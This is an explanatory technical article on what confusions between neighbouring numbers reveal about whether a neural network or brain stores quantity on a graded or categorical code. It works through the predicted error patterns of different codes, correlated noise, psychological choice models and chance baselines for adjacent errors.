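# Graded or categorical: what confusions between neighbouring numbers reveal about how a network stores quantity

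## What does it mean to store a number on a graded scale or as separate categories?

Artificial and biological neural networks often have to store a quantity, such as the digit in a photograph, the number of dots on a screen, or the sum of two numbers. They represent each value as a pattern of activity. In a graded code, the distance between two patterns grows with the difference between their values, so the pattern for 4 is close to those for 3 and 5 and far from the one for 9. In a categorical code, each value has its own separate pattern, and the pattern for 4 is as far from the one for 5 as from the one for 9. Much of the evidence about which code a network uses comes from which wrong numbers it gives when it makes mistakes.

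Suppose two systems each read a hundred images of every digit from 0 to 9, and both get 82% right. When they misread a 4, system A answers 3 or 5, while system B may answer any other digit. Accuracy doesn't show this difference, but a confusion matrix does. It is a table that counts how often the system gave each answer (column) for each true value (row). These are the rows for 3, 4 and 5.

| System A, true digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
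|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 82 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 82 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 82 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

| System B, true digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 82 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 82 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 82 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

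When the true digit is 4, all 18 of A's errors are neighbouring digits, 3 or 5. Four of B's 18 errors are also neighbours, which is the number expected by chance because 3 and 5 are two of the nine wrong digits.

### From the input to the answer

The representation of an input is the pattern of activity it produces, written as a vector, which is a list with one number per unit. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) examined three language models whose vectors each have 4,096 entries. Two images of a 4 rarely give the same vector, so researchers usually average over many inputs with the same value and measure the distances between the averages. One value can be mistaken for another because individual vectors scatter around these averages.

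A further stage, the readout, turns the stored representation into an answer. *An Ordinal Regression Framework for a Deep Learning Based Severity Assessment* (Wienholt, Hermans and colleagues, 2024) treats the readout as a separate, exchangeable part of networks trained to grade disease in chest X-rays on a five-step scale. One readout it describes picks the most active unit, while another picks the grade whose model vector is nearest to the output. Picking the most active unit makes sense for some codes but is useless for others. A confusion matrix therefore describes the whole path from input to answer, of which the stored code is only one part.

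To study the representation without relying on the network's own readout, researchers train a probe, a small model that reads the quantity from the vectors. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, fed the numbers up to 2,000 to two language models, fitted probes to the vectors for 1,800 of the numbers and tested the probes on the other 200. A probe also yields a confusion matrix, with columns for decoded values instead of answers. But a probe is itself a readout, built by the researcher, and its success shows only that the value is recoverable. Kumar and colleagues distinguish this claim from three others: that the vectors form a particular shape, that the shape belongs to the quantity in question and not to a related one, and that the network's output depends on it. They reached a verdict on whether the shape belongs to the quantity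 for 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing, and all four claims held for 46 of these.

### The codes and their distances

The simplest categorical code is the one-hot vector, which has one unit per value, switched on for that value and off for all others. Any two such vectors differ in exactly two places, so every pair lies √2, or about 1.41, apart. Points that are all the same distance apart form a simplex, the general case of the equilateral triangle and the tetrahedron. A categorical code does not need a dedicated unit for each value, because rotating the simplex can spread every value across all the units without changing the distances. Training can produce this geometry. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) recounts earlier theoretical work on "neural collapse", in which the representations of the classes converge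 to the corners of a simplex at a classifier's final layer. A simplex suits things without an order, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives the breed of a dog as an example.

The simplest graded code is a straight line, with each value placed in proportion to its size. A network with thousands of units can hold this line as a single direction in the space of its activity. A logarithmic line keeps the values in order but places larger ones closer together. If the value v sits at log(v + 1), where the added 1 allows v to be zero, the step from 0 to 1 measures 0.69 and the step from 8 to 9 only 0.11. An alternative from psychology is a linear scale on which the noise grows with the number. According to the review *Methodological aspects to be considered when measuring the approximate number system (ANS)*, both make similar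 predictions, because in both the patterns for larger numbers overlap increasingly. It is therefore hard to distinguish the two from errors alone.

In a thermometer code, each step switches on one more unit. With nine units, 3 is 111000000 and 4 is 111100000. Shah, Xue and Aamodt (2022), in *Label Encoding for Regression Networks*, call this a unary code. The number of units that differ between two codes is proportional to the difference between their values, and if the readout counts the active units, one faulty unit moves the answer by one step. Binary notation lacks this proportionality. The neighbours 3 (011) and 4 (100) differ in all three units, while 3 and 7 (111) differ in only one. The closest parallel to a thermometer code in the brain is a population of neurons that Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, recorded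 in monkeys. The activity of these cells changes steadily in one direction as the number of items in view goes from 2 to 32.

Other neurons have tuning curves. Each responds most to one preferred number and less to others the further they are from it. *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps* describes this pattern in human cells for the numbers one to five. Wienholt and colleagues use an artificial version that encodes grade 2 of 5 as (0.242, 0.399, 0.242, 0.054, 0.004). Such a code is graded only over a short range. If the curves have a standard deviation of one step, those more than about four steps apart no longer overlap, so all pairs beyond that distance are equally far apart. For example, 3 is much closer to 4 than to 9, but 0 and 3 are equally far from 9.

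Tuned cells can be hard to tell from thermometer-like ones. Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, simulated neurons whose activity either rose or fell with the logarithm of the number, added noise and applied the analysis that other researchers had used on monkey cells. The analysis classified many of the simulated neurons as "tuned" to 2, 3 or 4.

Some quantities wrap around, such as the days of the week and the months of the year, and Engels and colleagues found that two language models represent each of these sets in order around a circle. A circle of the ten digits puts 9 next to 0, which is convenient for arithmetic on last digits. Whether a network has such a circle can depend on its training. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a circular probe identified the last digit of numbers with 84% accuracy in a model trained on nine-digit addition,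 but with only 11% accuracy, about the same as guessing, in a model trained on three-digit addition.

If the circle climbs as it turns, the result is a helix, and 0 and 9 come apart again. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted the number representations of three language models with a generalised helix, made of one line and several circles:

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)]

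Here a is the number, C is a matrix fitted to the network, and the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. This code does not necessarily place neighbouring numbers close together. The circle of period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and numbers ten apart coincide on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. If we ignore the line and give all four circles a radius of 1, the number 3 is 2.40 from 4 but only 0.62 from 13. In GPT-J, the model that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied most closely, the components grow with the period, which weakens this effect.

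These shape names are approximate. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) finds that an ideal helix captures 69% of the variance in how the model Llama-3.1-8B represents a running count of characters. In the cases where Kumar and colleagues found strong support for a single shape, it was a torus or a helix whose radius changes.

Finally, a digit-wise code stores each digit of a number separately. Levy and Geva probed for one circle per digit, with the digit t at the point (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10), and recovered all the digits of a number about nine times in ten. For single-digit numbers, this code is the same as the circle. For longer numbers, distances in the code can be very different from differences in value. For example, 833 lies 0.62 from both 823 and 834, 1.18 from 633, and 2.00 from 829, which is only four less than 833.

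The table gives the straight-line distances for three pairs of digits. Each code has its own scale, so distances are comparable only within a row.

| Code | Vector for the value v | 3 to 4 | 3 to 9 | 0 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot (simplex) | one unit of ten switched on | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Straight line | v | 1.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 |
| Logarithmic line | log(v + 1) | 0.22 | 0.92 | 2.30 |
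| Thermometer | the first v of nine units switched on | 1.00 | 2.45 | 3.00 |
| Tuning curves | bell curves of height 1 and standard deviation 1, with units continuing past both ends | 0.89 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Circle | radius 1, ten steps per turn | 0.62 | 1.90 | 0.62 |
| Helix | the same circle, climbing 0.1 per step | 0.63 | 1.99 | 1.09 |
| Digit-wise | one such circle per digit | 0.62 | 1.90 | 0.62 |

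Only the two lines and the thermometer are graded over the whole range. In the circle, 9 is next to 0, so a network that answered 9 for 0 would be making a neighbouring error, but a researcher who counts steps on the number line would record a distant one.

### Order, spacing and the values in between

"Ordinal" can mean at least three things in this literature, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for the others. The weakest claim is that the values lie in order along some path. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, measure this with a rank correlation, which is at its maximum whenever positions rise with the values, even if the steps are unequal. They also show that a quantity can be recoverable without being in order. Their probes read the order of magnitude of numbers in a text with moderate success, but the averages for successive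 magnitudes did not form a clear ordered curve.

Values can lie mostly along one axis without being evenly spaced. Bassi and Tomar studied the depth of nested brackets, among other quantities, and found that over 90% of the variation between depths ran along a single axis in the middle and later layers. But in one of the models, Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 had its own direction, while depths 2 to 10 pointed almost the same way. Such a code separates "no bracket" from "some bracket" well but should do little to prevent mistaking 6 for 9.

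The strongest version of the graded claim is that the network also represents values between the ones it was trained on, so that a point halfway between 3 and 4 stands for something like 3.5. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on the circle of weekdays by moving the representation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The output barely changed near each day and changed fast in between, as one would expect of seven separate states. Clock times did not fill the gaps between days either. They shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. These controls cast doubt, at least for weekdays, on Engels and colleagues' interpretation of similar shifts as a sign of continuous time.

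Kantamneni and Tegmark report continuity for numbers because values they left out when fitting the helix still fell in the right places on it. But those values were whole numbers that the language model already handled well, so the result is stronger evidence for order and regular spacing than for a representation of values between 3 and 4. A confusion matrix over ten digits has the same limit, because no test image shows a 3.5.

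### Mixed codes and the inference from errors

Graded and categorical codes are the ends of a range. A code can combine the two by adding to the one-hot vectors a unit whose activity is proportional to the value. If that unit rises by 0.1 per step, neighbours lie 1.42 apart and 0 and 9 lie 1.68 apart, which is nearly categorical. If it rises by 1 per step, those distances are 1.73 and 9.11. Every step size between these also gives a legitimate code, so asking which of the two kinds a network has may be the wrong question.

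A network can also use several codes at once. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) attributes 55–63% of the variance in the distances between a language model's number representations to the logarithm of the number and 8–15% to its digit count. Levy and Geva note that other, redundant representations may exist alongside the digit circles they found. Brains also combine graded and categorical codes. Barnett and Fleming (2026) recount in *Distinct neural representations of perceptual and numerical absence in the human brain* that some neurons in monkeys fire most for zero and progressively less for larger numbers, while others fire for zero and respond equally little to all other numbers.

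The inference examined here is that a network whose errors fall mainly on neighbouring values stores the quantity in a graded code. It uses the network's answers as evidence about the representation, but the answers also depend on any noise and on how the representation is read out. Barnett and Fleming apply this inference to people who saw numerals and dot patterns while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields of their brains. Their decoder confused zero with 1 or 2 more often than with 4 or 5, and they take this, together with an analysis that lines the numbers up along one axis, to confirm a graded representation of zero. Levy and Geva also reason from errors, but towards a different code. Asked for a sum whose answer is 833, language models are more likely to produce 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, and Levy and Geva took this as a reason to look for a code that stores each digit separately.

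## Why does a graded code produce errors on neighbouring values?

To infer a code from errors, we need to know which errors each code would produce. Signal detection theory is the usual tool for working this out. *Statistical Decision Theory* (Ashby and Wenger, 2023) reviews the theory and its extension to several dimensions. The theory treats every pattern of activity as a fixed average plus random noise. A decision rule divides the space of possible patterns into regions, one per answer, and an error occurs when the noise moves a pattern into the wrong region.

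### From distance to confusion

Suppose the average patterns, or means, for two values lie a distance d apart, every unit has independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation s, and the decoder picks the nearest mean. If the two values are equally frequent, no other rule makes fewer errors, because with equal noise the nearest mean is the one most likely to have produced the pattern. The boundary between the two answers crosses the line joining the means at its midpoint, d/2 from each.

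Noise pushes a pattern in every direction, but only the part along the line joining the means can carry it over this boundary. That part is again Gaussian with standard deviation s, however many units there are. In a model with 4,096 units the whole noise vector is typically about 64s long, and nearly all of it is harmless. So the decoder picks the wrong one of the two values whenever a single Gaussian variable exceeds d/2, and the probability of this is

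P(wrong value) = Φ(−d/2s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Ashby and Wenger prove a more general version for any flat boundary b·x + c = 0. Patterns with mean μ land on its positive side with probability Φ((b·μ + c)/(s|b|)). If b is the difference between the two means and the boundary passes through the midpoint, the numerator is −d²/2 and |b| is d, which gives the formula above.

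The probability of an error depends only on the ratio of d, the distance between the two means, to s, the noise. Doubling all the distances and the noise together leaves the error rates unchanged, so errors can show how far apart two values are in units of noise, but not the distance itself. The probability falls steeply as the ratio grows, from 16% when the means are 2s apart to 0.13% when they are 6s apart.

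Now put the ten digits on a straight line, one unit apart. The boundaries lie at the half steps. The decoder reads a 4 correctly if the noise along the line stays within 0.5 of the mean, and it answers 3 or 5 if the noise is between 0.5 and 1.5. This gives the error rate and the adjacent share, which is the fraction of all errors that fall exactly one step from the true value:

error rate = 2Φ(−0.5/s)

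adjacent share = 1 − Φ(−1.5/s) / Φ(−0.5/s)

With s = 0.5, about 32% of the answers are wrong, and about 99% of these errors are adjacent. With s = 1, about 62% are wrong, and the adjacent share drops to 78%. If the true value is 4, the answer at s = 1 is 4 in 38% of cases, 3 and 5 in 24% each, 2 and 6 in 6% each, and 1 and 7 in 0.6% each.

These figures hold for the digits 2 to 7. The digits 0 and 9 have only one neighbour each, so their error rate is half as high. The digits 1 and 8 have a higher adjacent share, because patterns that fall beyond the ends of the scale are also read as 0 or 9.

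In a simplex, all means are equally far apart, so by symmetry every wrong answer is equally likely at any noise level. For a digit with two neighbours, the share of errors that land on a neighbour therefore stays at two in nine, or 22%, as in system B. The table compares the line with a one-hot code, a simplex whose means are all 1.41 apart.

| Noise s | Line: wrong answers | Line: adjacent share | One-hot: wrong answers | One-hot: adjacent share |
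|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% | over 99.9% | 2% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 99% | 33% | 22% |
| 1 | 62% | 78% | 66% | 22% |
| 2 | 80% | 44% | 80% | 22% |

When s is 0.5 or higher, the two codes have nearly the same accuracy and differ only in where their errors fall. System A, the digit reader with 82% accuracy whose errors all fell on neighbouring values, behaves like the line with s = 0.37. At that noise level, only about three errors in ten thousand would be more than one step from the correct value. System B behaves like the one-hot code with s = 0.39.

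The adjacent share on the line depends heavily on the noise, so a low share does not rule out a graded code. Above s = 3.9 the line produces fewer adjacent errors than the simplex, because the noise pushes many patterns past the ends of the scale, where they are read as 0 or 9. At that noise level nine answers in ten are wrong, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. The adjacent share is most informative when errors are fairly rare but numerous enough to count.

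### What the same noise does to other codes

On a logarithmic line that places each value v at ln v, the step from 2 to 3 is ln(3/2) = 0.41, while the step from 20 to 21 is only ln(21/20) = 0.05. With s = 0.1, the decoder misreads a 2 about 2% of the time and a 20 about 80% of the time. Nearly all the errors on 2 are adjacent, but only 44% of those on 20 are, although both numbers are on the same graded line. The standard deviation of the answers to v is roughly s times v, or 0.2 steps at 2 and 2 steps at 20. Errors on small numbers are also lopsided. The decoder reads a 2 as 3 about eighty times as often as it reads it as 1, because the step down to 1 is much longer than the step up to 3.

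A thermometer code is graded over its whole range but can still produce many distant errors, because two values k steps apart are separated by a distance of only √k. On the straight line, noise has to reach 0.5 to cause an error of one step and 1.5 to cause an error of two. In the thermometer code, the midpoint towards the next value is 0.5 away, and the midpoint towards the value after that is only 0.71 away. For values far from both ends, a noise level of s = 0.5 gives about 36% wrong answers, and only about 63% of those errors are adjacent, compared with 99% on the line at the same noise level.

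That calculation assumes all units are equally noisy, which may not be true of trained networks. In a network trained to locate points on faces, Shah and colleagues found that a unit is wrong most often when the true value is close to the value at which that unit switches. For a 4, written 111100000, the units most likely to be wrong are therefore the fourth and fifth, and flipping them gives 3 and 5 respectively. This kind of noise again concentrates the errors on neighbouring values.

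With tuning curves one step wide, the distance between two numbers' patterns stops growing once the numbers are about four steps apart. If s = 0.5, noise moves the pattern for 4 past the midpoint towards 5 in 19% of cases, towards 6 in 7%, and towards 8 and 9 in 3% each. Each percentage compares 4 with only one other number, and the probability of giving that number as the answer is lower because the other numbers compete with it. But the confusion matrix should show both the graded and the categorical signature, with a band of neighbouring errors on top of a nearly even background of distant ones.

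A circle of ten digits has no ends, so the errors on 0 fall equally on 1 and 9. The circle has twenty pairs of a true digit and a neighbouring answer, and eighteen of them are also neighbours on the number line. If noise is low and all digits are equally frequent, a network that confuses only neighbours on the circle therefore has an adjacent share of 90%. A code made of on–off units can also wrap around. Shah and colleagues also tested the Johnson code, which writes eight levels with four units, from 0000 for the first through 1111 for the fifth to 1000 for the last, so one faulty unit can turn the lowest level into the highest.

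On a helix that climbs 0.1 per step, with s = 0.2, noise crosses the midpoint between neighbouring digits in 6% of cases and the midpoint between 0 and 9 in 0.3%. If all the circles in Kantamneni and Tegmark's generalised helix had the same radius, confusions between numbers ten apart would be more common than confusions between adjacent numbers.

In a digit-wise code, each digit has its own noise. If 833 is stored as three circles with s = 0.2, the decoder misreads each digit in 12% of cases, almost always by one step. About 32% of the answers are then wrong, the same rate as on the line with s = 0.5. But only 29% of these errors are 832 or 834. Another 58% are 823, 843, 733 or 933, which are off by 10 or 100, and in the remaining 13% more than one digit is wrong. Most errors should therefore be multiples of 10 or 100, but errors of 1 should also occur unless something protects the units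 digit.

Levy and Geva use this contrast, expecting noise in a code for the value itself to scatter answers in a bell curve around the right one. Their example of 633 for 833 only partly fits a digit-wise code. Only one digit is wrong, as expected from such a code, but it is off by two steps. Simple noise around the circle would produce 733 far more often. An error like 633 suggests either that the digits are themselves categorical or that a mistake occurred during the addition.

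They also offer a reason why a network might adopt a digit-wise code. A relative error of 1% can turn a stored 120 into 121, whereas a 1% disturbance in any one digit is too small to change it. The three digit circles together give vectors of length √3. A straight line that fit a thousand values into vectors no longer than that would have steps of 0.0035, about 1/180 the size of a step on a digit circle. The digit-wise code makes far fewer errors at the same noise level, but its errors can be large.

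The next table lists the error pattern each code produces if the noise is equally strong in all directions and the decoder picks the nearest mean.

| Code | Predicted confusion matrix | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot (simplex) | errors spread evenly over each row at every noise level | 4 → any other digit |
| Straight line | a band along the diagonal, equally wide throughout | 4 → 3 or 5 |
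| Logarithmic line | a band that widens in proportion to the value | 2 → 3; 20 → 18 to 22 |
| Thermometer | a band with longer tails than on the line | 4 → 3 or 5, often 2 or 6 |
| Tuning curves | a band on an even background of distant errors | 4 → 3 or 5, sometimes any digit |
| Circle | a band, plus errors in the two corners where 0 meets 9 | 0 → 1 or 9 |
| Helix (one circle) | as for the circle, with fewer corner errors the steeper the climb | 0 → 1, rarely 9 |
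| Digit-wise (one circle per digit) | bands 1, 10 and 100 steps from the diagonal | 833 → 834, 823 or 933 |

### Noise that is not equal in all directions

All these signatures depend on the noise as much as on the means. Real noise is rarely equal in all directions, because units share inputs and therefore fluctuate together or against each other. A covariance matrix Σ describes such noise, with the variance of each unit on its diagonal and the shared variation of each pair of units elsewhere. The variance along the difference b between two means is then b·Σb/d² instead of s², and the formula for a decoder that picks the nearest mean becomes

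P(wrong value) = Φ(−d² / (2√(b·Σb)))

Apply this to the one-hot code. Two of its means differ in two units only, and if the noise in those units has correlation ρ, the formula reduces to

P(wrong value) = Φ(−1 / (s√(2(1 − ρ))))

If s is 0.25 and the units are uncorrelated, the probability of confusing two digits is 0.23% for every pair. Suppose instead that the units of neighbouring digits have a correlation of −0.5, so that the unit for 5 tends to fall when the unit for 4 rises, and all other pairs remain uncorrelated. The means are still 1.41 apart, but the probability for neighbours rises to 1.05%, and more than half of all errors are between adjacent digits. The confusion matrix then has a band along the diagonal even though the code is categorical.

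A positive correlation between the units for neighbouring numbers makes confusion between those numbers less likely, because the decoder compares the two units and a disturbance that raises both doesn't change the comparison. With a correlation of +0.5, the probability for neighbours falls to about 3 in 100,000, and adjacent errors almost disappear from the matrix.

The counterexample can be made exact by adding a fixed 1 before the thermometer code's nine units and a fixed 0 after them, then subtracting from each entry the one that follows it. The code for 3, which was 111000000, becomes 0001000000. Every thermometer code becomes a one-hot code in this way, with all means equally far apart. The noise of each old unit enters two neighbouring new units with opposite signs, so neighbours have a correlation of −0.5, or somewhat stronger at the two ends. Because the subtraction is reversible,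 the best possible decoders for the two codes give the same answer on every trial, and their confusion matrices are identical. If each one-hot unit again has noise of 0.25, about 99% of the errors are adjacent.

One of these codes is graded and the other categorical, judging by the distances between means. But the distances are the same in both codes when measured relative to the noise in the same direction, and a confusion matrix can reflect only these relative distances. Ashby and Wenger discuss a related limit in psychology. In experiments with two levels on each of two features, researchers can often stretch or rotate the space of a fitted model and get another model that predicts exactly the same answers but supports a different conclusion about how people decide. Researchers who study artificial networks are better placed than psychologists because they can record the vectors themselves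 and estimate the covariance, which they need in addition to the distances between means.

Correlated noise of this kind could plausibly come from the input. Suppose a network counts dots, sometimes misses one or counts one twice, and then stores the result in a one-hot code. The miscounts will make some of its answers off by one, even though the code itself has no order. They also make the code look slightly graded when the stored vectors are averaged for each true number. If the stored label is right in 82% of cases and one too high or one too low in 9% each, the averages for neighbouring numbers are 1.04 apart, while those for numbers at least three steps apart are 1.17 apart.

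### Shepard's and Luce's models

Psychologists have also modelled confusion matrices without any noise in the representation. In *Stimulus and response generalization* (1957), Shepard assumed that the probability of confusing two stimuli decays exponentially with the psychological distance between them. He added a separate process in which people confuse responses, with a probability that decays exponentially with the distance between the responses. In his model, an error on a neighbouring value can therefore come from either process.

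Luce's choice model of 1963 is more general. Nosofsky (1985), in *Luce's choice model and Thurstone's categorical judgment model compared*, sets it beside Shepard's. The probability of answering j when the true value is i is

P(j | i) = βⱼηᵢⱼ / Σₖ βₖηᵢₖ

Here ηᵢⱼ is the similarity of i and j. It lies between 0 and 1, is the same in both directions, and equals 1 when i = j. βⱼ is the response bias, a general preference for answer j. For ten digits, the model has 45 similarities and 9 free biases, which are fitted to a matrix with 90 free entries. Shepard's idea reduces the number of parameters by treating the values as points in a space and computing each similarity from the distance between two points.

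If all the similarities are equal and there is no bias, the errors spread evenly, as in a simplex. On a line with unit steps, the spread of errors depends on how similarity declines with distance. Under exponential decay, each further step multiplies the similarity by the same factor q. For values far from the ends, the error rate is then 2q/(1 + q), and the share of errors that fall on adjacent values is 1 − q. This adjacent share is 81% at an error rate of 32%, and 55% at an error rate of 62%. If similarity instead declines as a Gaussian, in proportion to e^(−d²), the shares are 99% and 78%. Gaussian noise on a line gives the same percentages, although the similarity model contains no noisy pattern and no boundary.

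Nosofsky found the same near-equivalence in data from Diana Kornbrot, who had asked two people to identify eight tones by loudness, once under neutral conditions and once with payoffs that favoured some answers. She had concluded that the errors supported Louis Thurstone's model, in which noisy impressions on a line fall between boundaries, and were strong evidence against Luce's. But her version of Luce's model used exponential similarity. When Nosofsky refitted it with Gaussian similarity, it did slightly better than Thurstone's in three of four cases and slightly worse in the fourth. For the first listener under neutral conditions, the chi-square misfit was 56.9 with exponential similarity, 35.0 with Gaussian similarity, and 36.7 and 40.4 for two versions of Thurstone's model. With payoffs, the exponential version's misfit was 289.0 and 245.5 for the two listeners, and no other model's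 exceeded 33.

Two people are a small sample, but there is also an algebraic reason to expect the result. A good fit of the noise model therefore does not show that the stored quantity was noisy, because a rule that divides the answers among similar candidates could also produce data that the model fits well. Even within the noise model, the source of the noise is uncertain. Ashby and Wenger point out that when the boundary is flat, noise in the pattern and noise in the boundary's position have the same effect, so only the sum of their variances can be estimated.

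Researchers have disputed the shape of this decline for decades. Shepard (1987) proposed exponential decay as a universal law of generalization. Shepard and Kannappan derive it from an inference instead of from noise. Someone who learns that one stimulus has a consequence assumes that it belongs to a region of stimuli with the same consequence, but doesn't know the region's location, size or shape. The chance that another stimulus lies in the same region then falls almost exponentially with its distance from the first. Nosofsky (1988) objected that his identification data followed a Gaussian.

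His earlier comparison suggests how both could be right. In the data sets he examined, exponential decay fitted data from people who were still learning which answer went with which stimulus, and the Gaussian fitted data from people with long practice. The noise derivation is therefore a fair guide to how errors should fall off with distance for practised observers. Early in learning, the same graded scale may produce many more errors on distant values.

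Luce's model also makes a prediction, called quasi-symmetry, that needs no assumption about distance. For any three values, the probabilities of confusing the first with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the first should have the same product as the probabilities of the reverse confusions, because the biases cancel and similarity is the same in both directions. De Soete (1984), in *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data*, tested the model's assumptions on ten published confusion matrices and found systematic violations of quasi-symmetry. Many psychologists assume that noise grows with the size of a number, which would violate quasi-symmetry because a large number would be mistaken for a small one more easily than the reverse. A symmetric table of similarities can therefore miss an asymmetry that matters for quantities in particular.

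## How many neighbouring errors would chance alone produce?

Neighbouring errors are evidence for a graded code only if there are more of them than chance alone would produce. The chance baseline is the number of neighbouring errors we would expect if wrong answers were unrelated to the true value. It depends on how many values there are and how often each occurs, both as the true value and as an answer.

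### Evenly spread errors

Suppose N values occur equally often, the error rate is the same for all of them, and a system that makes an error is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers. The confusion matrix has N(N − 1) cells off the diagonal, all with the same expected count. There are N − 1 neighbouring pairs, and each accounts for two cells because either value can be mistaken for the other. The baseline for the adjacent share is therefore

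2(N − 1) / N(N − 1) = 2/N

Within a single row, the baseline is 2/(N − 1) for a value with two neighbours and 1/(N − 1) for a value at either end of the scale. For ten digits these are 22% and 11%, and the average over all ten rows is 20%.

Mean error size and off-by-one accuracy have similar baselines. An error of k steps can occur in 2(N − k) cells, so evenly spread errors average (N + 1)/3 steps. Off-by-one accuracy is the fraction of all answers, including correct ones, that lie within one step of the true value. If a system guesses uniformly, all N² cells are equally likely. N of them are correct and 2(N − 1) are adjacent, so the expected off-by-one accuracy is (3N − 2)/N².

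| Number of values | Adjacent share | Mean error size | Off-by-one accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 1.33 | 77.8% |
| 4 | 50% | 1.67 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 40% | 2.00 | 52.0% |
| 10 | 20% | 3.67 | 28.0% |
| 20 | 10% | 7.00 | 14.5% |

On short scales, pure guessing can produce so many neighbouring errors that it looks like knowledge of the order. Off-by-one accuracy also counts correct answers, which dominate it. System B, the digit reader whose errors have no order, has an off-by-one accuracy of almost 86%, mostly because it is right 82% of the time.

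### When some values are more common than others

The baseline of 2/N is often too low, because values and answers are rarely spread evenly. Take the values 1 to 9, and suppose that 4, 5 and 6 each occur 30% of the time while the other six values share the remaining 10%. A system that has learned these frequencies but cannot see the input draws its answers from the same distribution. It is right 27% of the time and off by exactly one step 38% of the time, so its adjacent share is

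0.382 / (1 − 0.272) = 52%

Evenly spread errors would give 2/9, or 22%. The excess arises because the common true values and the common answers happen to be next to each other. The other two measures are just as misleading here. Mean error size is 1.8 steps instead of 3.3, and off-by-one accuracy is 65% instead of 31%.

The adjacent share remains 52% if the system recognises most inputs and guesses in this way only for the rest. Good overall accuracy therefore does not rule out guessing as the source of the adjacent errors. A system that always answered 5 would score even higher, with an adjacent share of 86% and an off-by-one accuracy of 90%.

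The problem can arise in real data. In *Exploring the Semantic Content of Unsupervised Graph Embeddings* (2018), Bonner, Kureshi and colleagues studied methods that assign a vector to every member of a network, such as a Facebook user, and trained probes to read each member's position in the network from its vector. One measure of position was eigenvector centrality, which is high for members whose contacts are themselves well connected. They took logarithms of the values and sorted them into six classes, but the classes were still unequal in size. Their figures imply that the largest class for this measure held about 31% of the Facebook users.

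For two families of methods, the probe's wrong answers tended to be close to the true class, and Bonner and colleagues concluded that users with similar centrality have similar vectors. They compared the probe's accuracy with three kinds of guessing: uniform, in proportion to the class frequencies, and always choosing the largest class. The best probes on one method's vectors were right 63% of the time, about twice the rate for always choosing the largest class. But they didn't check how many of the errors would fall in neighbouring classes by chance. With six equal classes, random guessing would already put 33% of errors next to the true class, and unequal classes could raise that share.

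In their data, the vectors from another method, SDNE, serve as a partial control. They produced no such clustering near the diagonal, although the users and class sizes were the same, so class sizes alone are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But the two probes may have differed in how often they gave each answer, and a proper baseline should also take those frequencies into account.

### Keeping the totals and ignoring the diagonal

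Statisticians have a suitable baseline, the quasi-independence model, for tables in which two people classify the same cases. It sets aside the diagonal, where the two people agree, and assumes independence only among the disagreements. *A Markov Basis for Conditional Test of Common Diagonal Effect in Quasi-Independence* (2008) gives the example of two pathologists diagnosing carcinoma. The diagonal counts in such a table are relatively large, so a model that treated the two diagnoses as unrelated would fail simply because the pathologists often agree. Leo Goodman analysed quasi-independence models in *The Analysis of Cross-Classified Data* (1968).

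In a confusion matrix, the model gives the expected number of times that the true value i receives the wrong answer j as

mᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ for i ≠ j

Here aᵢ is larger for values that the system often misreads, and bⱼ is larger for common wrong answers. Each diagonal cell has its own parameter, so the model fits the correct answers exactly and they don't affect the fit to the errors.

The fit starts with a table that has 0 in every diagonal cell and 1 everywhere else. It scales each row so that its sum equals the number of observed errors on that value, then scales each column so that its sum equals the number of times that value was given as a wrong answer. It alternates between rows and columns until the numbers stop changing. The baseline for the adjacent share is the sum of the cells next to the diagonal, divided by the total number of errors.

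It matters that the totals come from the errors alone. Suppose each digit occurs 100 times, but some images of 3, 4, 5 and 6 are badly printed. When the network can't read one of these, it picks one of the other three at random. The network still gives each digit as its answer about 100 times, so a baseline computed from the full totals is 20%. But six of the twelve possible confusions are between neighbours, so half of the errors are adjacent even though the guesses are random. The quasi-independence model also gives 50%.

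The model can attribute part of a real ordering effect to differences between individual values. Suppose that all errors fall on neighbours and that each neighbouring pair is confused equally often. The two end values then have half as many errors as the others, so in the fitted model they are easy to recognise and rarely chosen as wrong answers. The expected share of errors on neighbours becomes 2/(N − 1) for N values. This is 22% for ten values, still far below the observed 100%, but 67% for four.

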